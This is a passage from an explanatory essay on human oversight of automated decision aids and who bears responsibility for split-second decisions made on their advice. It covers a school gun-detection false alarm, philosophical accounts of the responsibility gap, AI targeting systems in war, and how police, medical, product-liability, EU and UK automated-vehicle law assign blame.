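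The lawsuit instead alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. Whichever account is right, the cancellation did not stop anyone from using the original picture to start a new police response by phone. The principal's doubt may also not have reached the officers. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, mentions that the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit also alleges that they had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

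Sending an alert to more people increases the chance that one of them misses the cancellation. If each recipient had a 2% chance of missing it and calling the police, the chance of at least one call would be about 10% with five recipients and 26% with fifteen. These hypothetical figures show why the inspector general told the district to review how many people receive alerts. The office also recommended training twice a year and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district could not produce attendance records for the training it said it had given before the system went live.

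The inspector general found that the software was not biased because it examines objects and movement, not race. That doesn't show whether false alerts are equally common for different groups, which would require counting them. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. The investigators also concluded that the position of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, whereas the company had blamed the lighting and colours on the bag.

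The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% needed a police response. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats this as a false positive rate above 99%. The two figures are not quite the same, because a correct alert might not need a police response, for example if the camera saw an officer's own gun. Either way, the safety team's cancellations are essential, because without them armed officers would respond to thousands of false alerts.

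The four students sued the district, the police, Omnilert and several individuals on 17 November 2026. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they want damages and a court order stopping the district from using the software until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on their claims. The district says it retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and will adopt the inspector general's recommendations. It still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). Omnilert has apologised to the students and says a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

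A survivor of a school shooting in Tennessee is also suing Omnilert over the opposite error, because its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun, as Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. Raising the alert threshold to prevent another false alarm like Kenwood's could make the software miss more guns. Making cancellations more effective would avoid that risk, provided the people who cancel alerts are rarely wrong.

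### What a working override needs

These cases suggest five requirements. A system that lacks one of them may still be worth using, but its owner shouldn't count on the person to catch its mistakes.

- Time: The whole response, including the system's own delay, has to fit before the action becomes irreversible. Organisations should test this with people who are tired or busy with something else, and count how many respond too late.
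- Independent information: The person needs evidence that the system did not produce, such as a link to another radar or a direct view of the object. They also need to know which mode the system is in and what will happen if they do nothing.
- Authority without penalty: People must be able to stop the system without fear of punishment for a reasonable decision that turns out badly. After the F/A-18's loss, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If an organisation punishes only people who fail to stop a wrong action, they may cancel too many correct ones. If it punishes only those who let a threat through, they may never cancel anything.
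- A safe default: The outcome should be tolerable if the person does nothing. A car can stop, and a fighter can pull up. Missile defence often has no such option, so its designers have to choose the less harmful default for each kind of target. Automatic fire may be justified against ballistic missiles but not against aircraft.
- A cancellation that reaches everyone acting on the alert: It should change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the picture sees that staff have cancelled it. Police dispatchers should also check an alert's current status before sending officers, and tell officers already on their way if it changes. A person who has new evidence of a gun must still be able to call the police, but should report it as new evidence and mention the earlier cancellation.

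## Who is responsible when a person had seconds

The software, a reviewer, the principal and the police all played a part in the armed response to a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School. Whether any one of them was responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

Causal responsibility belongs to whoever or whatever made a difference to the outcome, which at Kenwood includes the software. People are morally responsible only if they had enough knowledge and control to be judged fairly for what they did. Blaming them means also judging that they acted wrongly. A person can also have a duty to answer for an outcome, which means explaining the decision and repairing the harm where possible. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, uses "accountability" to mean the duty to explain and justify a decision, and distinguishes it from responsibility for carrying out a task.

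A person can have a duty to explain a decision without deserving blame for it. Suppose a captain fires only when he is at least 89% sure that an aircraft is attacking, as the rule in the earlier example required. As many as 11 in 100 of his shots could still hit something harmless. When one does, he has caused the deaths, he made the decision knowingly and he owes an explanation, but he may have done nothing wrong. An inquiry that looks only at the outcome would condemn him for a decision it would have praised if the aircraft had been attacking.

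### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it is unfair to hold its maker or operator responsible for the results. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. According to Nyholm's (2017) summary in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sparrow argued that the programmers can't fully control or predict the weapon, the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine what it does, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow also held that someone must be responsible for killings in war, and concluded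 that using such weapons is wrong.

Both were writing about machines that act on their own, but a similar argument applies to a person who makes the final decision in seconds:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge of what they were doing and enough control over it.
2. Someone with seconds to act on a machine's advice has too little of either.
3. The people who designed and deployed the system could not foresee this particular outcome.
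4. The machine can't be responsible.
5. So no one is responsible.

A person can be responsible for a harm without having knowledge and control at the moment it happens. A drunk driver who brakes too late may have had no chance of stopping in time, but is responsible for having driven drunk. Nyholm similarly argues that someone who chooses to use a machine that acts at random, knowing it is dangerous and unpredictable, is responsible for the harm it does. This argument applies to people who had a choice, but a junior officer whose superiors put him in front of a console did not choose the machine and may not know how often it is wrong.

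A person with only a few seconds sometimes still has enough knowledge and control to be responsible. People are responsible for the checks they had time to make, which may be very few. On the Vincennes, the captain's chief adviser on air defence had no time to investigate the Airbus fully, but one look at his console would have shown that it was climbing. It is fair to ask why he didn't look, even though nobody could expect him to identify the aircraft.

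The argument is weakest where it excuses the people who set up the system. They can often estimate how many alerts will be false, as in the gun camera example, even if they can't foresee which ones. In the missile example, two more seconds would have cut the officer's late responses from 37% to 5%, so whoever settled for 8 seconds when 10 were possible accepted most of those late responses. The same applies to whoever decides how many screens one guard must watch. These people had weeks to decide and could have asked for test results, so they bear responsibility for many split-second errors.

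Tracing responsibility back in this way may still not identify anyone to blame. The supplier may have set the threshold, the school may have planned the response and the police may have decided the staffing, so each can blame the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex. Everyone may also have chosen sensibly, and the harm may have been one of the errors they had reason to accept. Even then, someone should explain the choices to the people harmed and compensate them. Before switching the system on, an organisation can make sure of this by recording who approved the threshold, the staffing and the time allowed.

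Some critics also dispute the claim that machines can't be responsible, which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* examines at length. The dispute matters little for current decision aids. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a gun detector, but that doesn't give an injured student an explanation from somebody who could have chosen differently.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest filling the gap by agreement, with a person of sufficiently high standing accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then have someone who must answer to them, and that person would have a strong reason to find out how the weapon behaves before allowing its use. But volunteering for blame doesn't make someone deserve it. If a minister accepts responsibility for a weapon that then fails in a way no test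 could have revealed, punishing the minister satisfies a demand for punishment without identifying anyone who did wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap at all, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. That seems right about blame, since some accidents are nobody's fault, but it doesn't seem right about the duty to answer for what happened.

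### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame someone, and it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were using. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for a Patriot officer may also have blamed the wrong person. By contrast, no one in the Navy was disciplined after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655.

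*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested how the public assigns responsibility. Each of 250 people was given one of five stories in which a car drives itself well for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver always fails, and the car crashes. The stories differ in whether he had been paying attention, had been distracted for a few seconds or had been distracted for longer. When he was distracted, it was either because he had chosen to use the car's screen or because his mind had wandered.

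Participants put most of the responsibility on the driver. On a 100-point scale, the researchers' statistical model estimated responsibility ratings about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not shift any responsibility to the car or the manufacturer. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference.

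Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because anyone's mind wanders when supervising a machine for a long time. But their questions about responsibility covered legal, causal and moral responsibility as well as the duties of a role. Some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, and they could also have thought that the manufacturer had made that job impossible.

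Other research suggests that people don't single out humans for blame. In three studies with 628 people, which included military and medical cases, Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The drivers in Beckers's stories may have attracted blame because people think a driver must always be ready to take over. If so, a manufacturer can create a crumple zone just by writing that duty into the terms of use, whether or not anyone can fulfil it. The same trade-off could protect a careless operator who says that the computer told him to act. *Hiding Behind Machines* warns both that operators may become scapegoats for technical failures and that people may delegate to machines to avoid punishment.

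There is a good case for naming a responsible person anyway. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with others, and this can also happen when they share it with a machine. *Check the box!* gives this as one possible cause of automation bias. Someone who knows they will have to justify a decision has a reason to check it more carefully. An essay on AI targeting in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that commanders could lose their careers, and potentially their liberty, if they get a strike wrong.

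It makes sense to hold a person responsible only if more care could have changed the result. A commander with an hour to review a strike can ask for another source, but more care doesn't help an officer whose veto takes effect only after launch. A useful test is whether a more careful person in the same seat, with the same screen and the same seconds, would have prevented the harm often enough to matter. If not, naming the person who decided makes them a crumple zone, blamed for harm they had little power to prevent, and the organisation should instead name whoever set the time limit.

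### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who want to keep people responsible for weapons often ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase became popular partly because it is vague. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in 2018, with two conditions called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If there is a good reason not to fire, such as civilians being present, the system's behaviour should change accordingly. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

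In a hypothetical case, a ship's defence system fires at incoming missiles unless an officer vetoes the shot. It labels an airliner as a missile, and she has 5 seconds to respond. The system fails the tracking condition if it ignores the airliner's steady climb along a scheduled route, since she and her superiors would regard those facts as reasons to hold fire. Her veto could make up for this only if she can see the route and respond in time. If the system held fire on aircraft following that route unless she confirmed the threat, it would track those reasons without requiring her to act within the 5 seconds.

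Tracing also fails if it rests on the officer alone and she doesn't know how often the system mislabels aircraft or which mode it is in. It may succeed through the commander who chose automatic mode after reading the test results. In that case the commander has some meaningful human control over the system, but the officer does not, and her presence at the console doesn't add to it.

This account explains why control doesn't always require a person to act. An F-16 that pulls itself out of a dive while its pilot is unconscious still responds to his reasons, because he would not want to hit the ground. One weakness is that an official who has read a test report and never sees a target could satisfy the tracing condition for thousands of strikes. That official can answer for the policy but may know nothing about a particular strike. Tracking is also hard to test, since the people involved may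 disagree about which reasons matter most. The conditions are better for finding where control is missing than for certifying that a system has enough.

### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for the causal part of the problem. They measure how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the person and not from the machine. Let Y be the machine's output and Z the outcome, such as whether a ship fires. The person's share is

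share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's output. The person's share is 0% if the output determines the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the output reveals nothing about the outcome.

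Suppose an aid advises "fire" half the time and "hold" half the time, and an officer follows both kinds of advice 95% of the time. She fires in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) = 0.286 bits

Her share is therefore about 29%. The next table gives the share for other rates of following the same balanced advice.

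| Advice followed | Person's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |

The last row shows the main weakness of the measure. An officer who ignores the screen and flips a coin follows the advice half the time and gets a share of 100%, although she uses no judgment. An officer who always does the opposite of the machine's advice gets 0%, because anyone who knows the advice can predict what she will do.

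Even in the 95% row, the measure doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time and makes both kinds of error equally often. One officer overrides it only when it is wrong, and is always right. Another overrides it at random 5% of the time and is right in about 90% of cases, which is worse than the aid alone. Both officers have a share of 29%. An organisation that uses the measure should therefore also record how often people reject right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

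A share close to zero still shows that an officer hardly affects what happens, whatever her job description says. In Douer and Meyer's calculations for an optimal user, the share drops below 20% when the machine's d′ (its ability to tell targets from harmless objects) is more than twice the person's. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be futile, and warn that it may expose people to unjustified legal liability. However, their model does not include time. It gives consent and veto the same share, although the two can lead to opposite outcomes when a person responds too late.

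Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model with behaviour. Sixty students played factory inspectors and judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict, and each student worked with both a good machine and a poor one. For half the students, the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped heavily, which made those students poor judges.

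| Student | Machine | Best possible share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor judge | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good judge | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good judge | Good | 47% | 60% |

People who judged poorly but had a good machine should have left nearly everything to it, but their share was almost four times the ideal. They did worse than they would have by always following the light. A larger human share is therefore not an improvement in itself, and a rule that rewarded officers for a high share could lead to deaths.

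The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. Poor judges gave themselves 2.5 with the good machine and 4.3 with the poor one, while good judges gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. After rescaling, these ratings closely followed the measured shares, so people seem to have a fair sense of how much they contribute. When the researchers asked whether a person using the good machine "remains responsible for the classification process", the poor judges, who had rated their own contribution with that machine at 2.5, gave an average of 4.3. The two questions differ too much to compare directly, but the results fit the view that someone can contribute little and still have a duty to answer. The students saw each rectangle for 30 seconds, so the experiment can't show how haste affects either rating.

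If the good machine's designers lower its threshold to catch almost every defect, it also flags 65% of the items without defects. Under the model, a poor judge should then take on 73% of the decision instead of 12%, despite being much worse than the machine at telling the items apart. A supplier who lowers a threshold therefore leaves more of the decision to the user, who may lack the time or skill to make it.

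### Targets nominated by AI

A crew threatened by an approaching missile has to decide before it arrives, but there is usually no such deadline for approving a list of people or buildings to bomb. Commanders decide how many targets their staff should approve in a day and how many people will check them, so if an officer has only seconds for each target, that limit is usually somebody's choice.

The best-known case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used to search its data for suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked before authorising a strike, often only to confirm that the target was a man. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, also said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify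 terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. By contrast, Hehir (2026), arguing for binding rules on autonomous weapons in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, treats approvals within seconds as established. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records.

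What an officer checks matters more than how many seconds the check takes, although the Lemkin Institute argues that a 20-second assessment can't amount to meaningful control over targeting. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a target whom analysts have already verified is still in the same place. But an officer who checks only that the target is a man can't catch an innocent man whom the system has mistaken for a militant. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 10 women but leaves 90 wrongly marked men, about 9% of the remaining names.

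The two accounts also imply that different people are responsible. If Abraham's sources are right, officers approved targets with almost no evidence of their own, under a procedure that their superiors had set or tolerated. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders accepted a known level of doubt when they set the rules. Either way, those who chose the threshold and the procedure bear much of the responsibility. Officers who knew how little they were checking also bear some, since they had more freedom to slow down than a crew under missile attack.

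The United States used its Maven system in the 2026 war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues write that before the war, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model during the war and helped to generate and prioritise targets. At the widely cited pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a single team making the decisions one after another would have had about 86 seconds for each, which is the figure given in the essay. Twenty teams working at once would each have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets long before the war. Still, the time to review each strike shrinks quickly if the number of strikes grows faster than the staff.

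During the war, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hehir puts the toll at nearly 200 children and teachers and writes that most accounts blame human error. American officials have confirmed that AI assisted air strikes in Iran, but this doesn't establish that AI had any role in Minab. An AI system could have nominated the school, moved an old and mistaken entry up a list, or played no part. If the error was already in the database, the people who maintained it and those who failed to check it bear much of the responsibility, regardless of what software was used afterwards. The school itself was no reason to decide within seconds, because a building can't move.

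Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance told Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, at its 16 September 2026 hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A log of clicks shows that someone approved each strike. To show control, a military would also need to know how often its officers reject targets, whether they reject bad targets more often than good ones, and what evidence they saw that did not come from the AI. A House bill from July 2026 would address the need for such evidence by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source (Axios, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*).

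The Pentagon's position is more reasonable than its critics sometimes allow. Its policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can exercise when they set the rules for a system, and doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Its Defense Science Board wrote in 2012 that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree", which puts the responsibility on the people in charge and is close to Nyholm's view. Delay can also be deadly, because a mobile missile launcher may fire or disappear while officers wait for another source. Even ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent policy attention to AI targeting, acknowledges a serious military case for systems that process information faster than any human team. Training may also help, as the West Point cadets' results suggest.

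However, holding commanders responsible for how they use AI requires investigators to find out what the AI did. After an American strike in Kabul killed civilians in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. According to Hehir, when the department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without a record of what the AI did, nobody can tell whether the fault lay with the software, the officer who approved its target or the commander who set how long the officer had to decide.

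## How the law assigns responsibility

Several bodies of law assign responsibility for split-second decisions made on a machine's advice. American police officers are judged under the Constitution, doctors under the law of negligence, software makers under product liability and commanders under the law of war. These laws differ in how much they allow for lack of time and in whether a person is legally safer following the machine or overruling it.

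### The police officer

The leading American case on police force arose from a mistaken suspicion. In 1984, an officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, saw Dethorne Graham hurry into a shop and out again, suspected a crime and stopped the car he was in. Graham was diabetic and had gone in for orange juice. Other officers handcuffed him and threw him head first into a police car before the first officer learned that nothing had happened in the shop. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries.

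In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Courts must also allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often have to make in tense and uncertain situations. FLETC's *Part II*, a training text from the federal police academies, explains that only facts the officer reasonably knew at the time count, whether they help or hurt the officer's case.

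Some federal courts later considered only the moment of danger when judging whether an officer's use of force was reasonable. In 2016, Texas officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes after a radio alert about unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill and, two seconds later, fired into it without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

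In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts cannot judge a police shooting only by the moment of the threat. Courts must consider all the circumstances, an inquiry that "has no time limit", although the moment of the shooting will often matter most. The Court did not decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger, for example by jumping onto the driver's car, counts against him. Four justices added in a separate opinion that an officer has no safe option when a driver pulls away from a traffic stop, and only a few seconds to choose.

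Neither case involved AI, but together they suggest how a court might treat an officer responding to a false alert. Suppose a camera mistakes a boy's bag of crisps for a gun, the dispatcher reports an armed person, and an officer shoots the boy when he reaches into his pocket. Under the approach the justices rejected, a court would have considered only the boy's movement. Now it must also consider the alert. The alert can help the officer's case, because a report of a gun makes an ambiguous movement look more dangerous. It can also help the boy's family if the dispatcher said the alert was unconfirmed, or if the officer knew that nearly all such alerts were false.

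Courts judge an officer on what he knew, so the cancellation of an alert would not count against him if it never reached him. A police force that tells its officers little about how often alerts are wrong may therefore make their use of force easier to defend.

It is also unclear whether an AI alert alone justifies a stop. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun did not justify stopping and searching him. Unlike an anonymous caller, a detector has a track record that police can check, so a court could ask what share of its alerts are correct. A share of 9%, as in the gun camera example, might not be enough to support the stop. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), officers may stop someone because of another department's bulletin only if that department had good enough grounds to issue it. Officers who relied in good faith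 on a bulletin issued without those grounds may still have a defence against damages. If courts treat AI alerts the same way, a stop could be unlawful even though nobody at the scene is liable for it.

Officers also have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Because there is so little case law on AI alerts, this immunity would probably protect many of them. A city has no such immunity, but the victim must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A rule that sends armed officers to every unchecked alert might count as such a policy.

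### The doctor

A doctor is negligent if no reasonably careful doctor would have acted that way in the same circumstances. An emergency is one of those circumstances, so the standard already allows for haste. Some American states give doctors more protection. In Texas, patients who sue over emergency department care generally have to prove wilful and wanton negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence.

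The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a right one. It also reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

There are few verdicts to learn from, so researchers have surveyed potential jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual dose five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have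 made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

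| Dose given | AI had recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | The same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | The standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected a doctor more than following normal practice did. In 2023, the AI's support raised ratings from Americans by only 0.42 points, about a third as much. The effect was in the same direction both times, but its size may depend on the sample or on what people think of AI at the time.

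Participants were more forgiving of doctors in these stories who accepted wrong advice from the machine than of those who rejected correct advice. But the participants' ratings are not verdicts, and real jurors would hear experts from both sides. The doctors in the stories also had plenty of time to choose a dose.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a different error, the missed diagnosis. They gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a patient was suing a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The next table shows how many sided with the patient (figures from 2 Minute Medicine, 2025).

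| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | 56% | 65% |
| It also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| It also missed the problem, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

When the AI missed the same problem as the radiologist, this gave the radiologist no significant protection unless participants also learned the AI's error rate. Participants probably saw a problem that a usually reliable AI had missed as a hard case. When the AI had found the problem, the radiologist fared worse, and Bernstein warns that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had used no AI.

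In a follow-up study of 282 people, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI found. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found him at fault when he read the scan once, with the AI's result, but only 53% did when he read it before and after seeing the result. Doctors can protect themselves this way only if they have time for a second look. A doctor with thirty seconds to decide on a transfusion would have to rely on the law's general allowance for emergencies.

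### The organisation that uses the system

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, rather than on the person at the screen. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The supplier must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. It must also enable them to disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation, and to stop the system in a safe state. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

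Article 14 sets no minimum time for oversight. But it requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system whose stop button works only after the harm is done. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is weaker. A supplier might meet it with a paragraph in the manual, although people who know about a bias may still act on it.

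Remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, has a stricter rule: nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each passes 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones, like the careful checker in the gun camera example. If their errors are independent, together they pass 81% of true matches and only 4% of false ones. The second check makes officials less likely to stop an innocent person but more likely to miss a wanted one, and it takes longer. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That exception could cover police officers on the street, who have the least time for a second check and can do the most harm without one.

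As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include biometric identification and some police systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products, such as medical devices. If a model was on the market before the relevant date, its supplier may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities.

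Several systems in the earlier examples fall partly or wholly outside the article. A camera that detects guns but does not identify people is not clearly on the high-risk list. Cars and airliners come under their own safety laws, which will incorporate parts of the AI Act's requirements. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons, including that public international law governs military activity.

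### The maker

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation, which Article 14 does not. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

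The directive contains no special rule for quick decisions, but its test of safety includes how people will foreseeably use the product. The preamble gives the example of a machine user who loses concentration, and states that warnings cannot make a defective product safe. A supplier that sells a decision aid for use within seconds would therefore struggle to argue that users should have spent a minute checking its output.

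The law also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker does not. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

If a defective product and a third party's mistake together cause harm, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. Suppose faulty software labels a harmless man as armed, and a guard who could have cancelled the alert doesn't. The maker cannot reduce its payment to the man by blaming the guard, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the guard's employer under national law. This limits how far a company can use the person at the screen as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails.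 If the careless user is also the victim, however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

It is harder to predict how courts will treat an error that the supplier had disclosed. A detector that flags 0.1% of harmless scenes, as its specification states, has not malfunctioned when it flags a bag of crisps. The victim would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect fewer false alarms or a safer way of handling them.

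### The driver and the car company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that can drive themselves as safely as careful and competent human drivers. It calls the person in the driving seat the *user-in-charge*. This person commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. If the car signals them to take over, the immunity lasts until the time allowed for taking over runs out. They then have a driver's responsibilities again, even if they have not touched the wheel.

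To get authorisation, the company must show that the car gives people long enough to prepare, drives safely in the meantime and copes safely if nobody responds. These duties matter because the slowest driver in the simulator experiment described earlier needed 25.7 seconds to resume control. If the car allowed 10 seconds, that driver would be legally responsible for more than 15 seconds before regaining control.

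The company behind the car is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives them false safety information or withholds information they need. An earlier law from 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must be fit to drive.

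The immunity could discourage people from stepping in. A user who sees the car heading for a cyclist can brake, but taking control makes them answerable for what happens next. Most people would brake anyway, to avoid hurting someone. The immunity is more likely to deter users who suspect a mistake but aren't sure.

The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The immunity does not extend to cars that only assist a driver, however well they steer. The person at the wheel of such a car remains the driver throughout, even if the car gives one second's warning before handing back control.

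### The commander

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that weapon systems leave the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". In May 2026, Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the directive was still in effect. A Pentagon official told him that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully.

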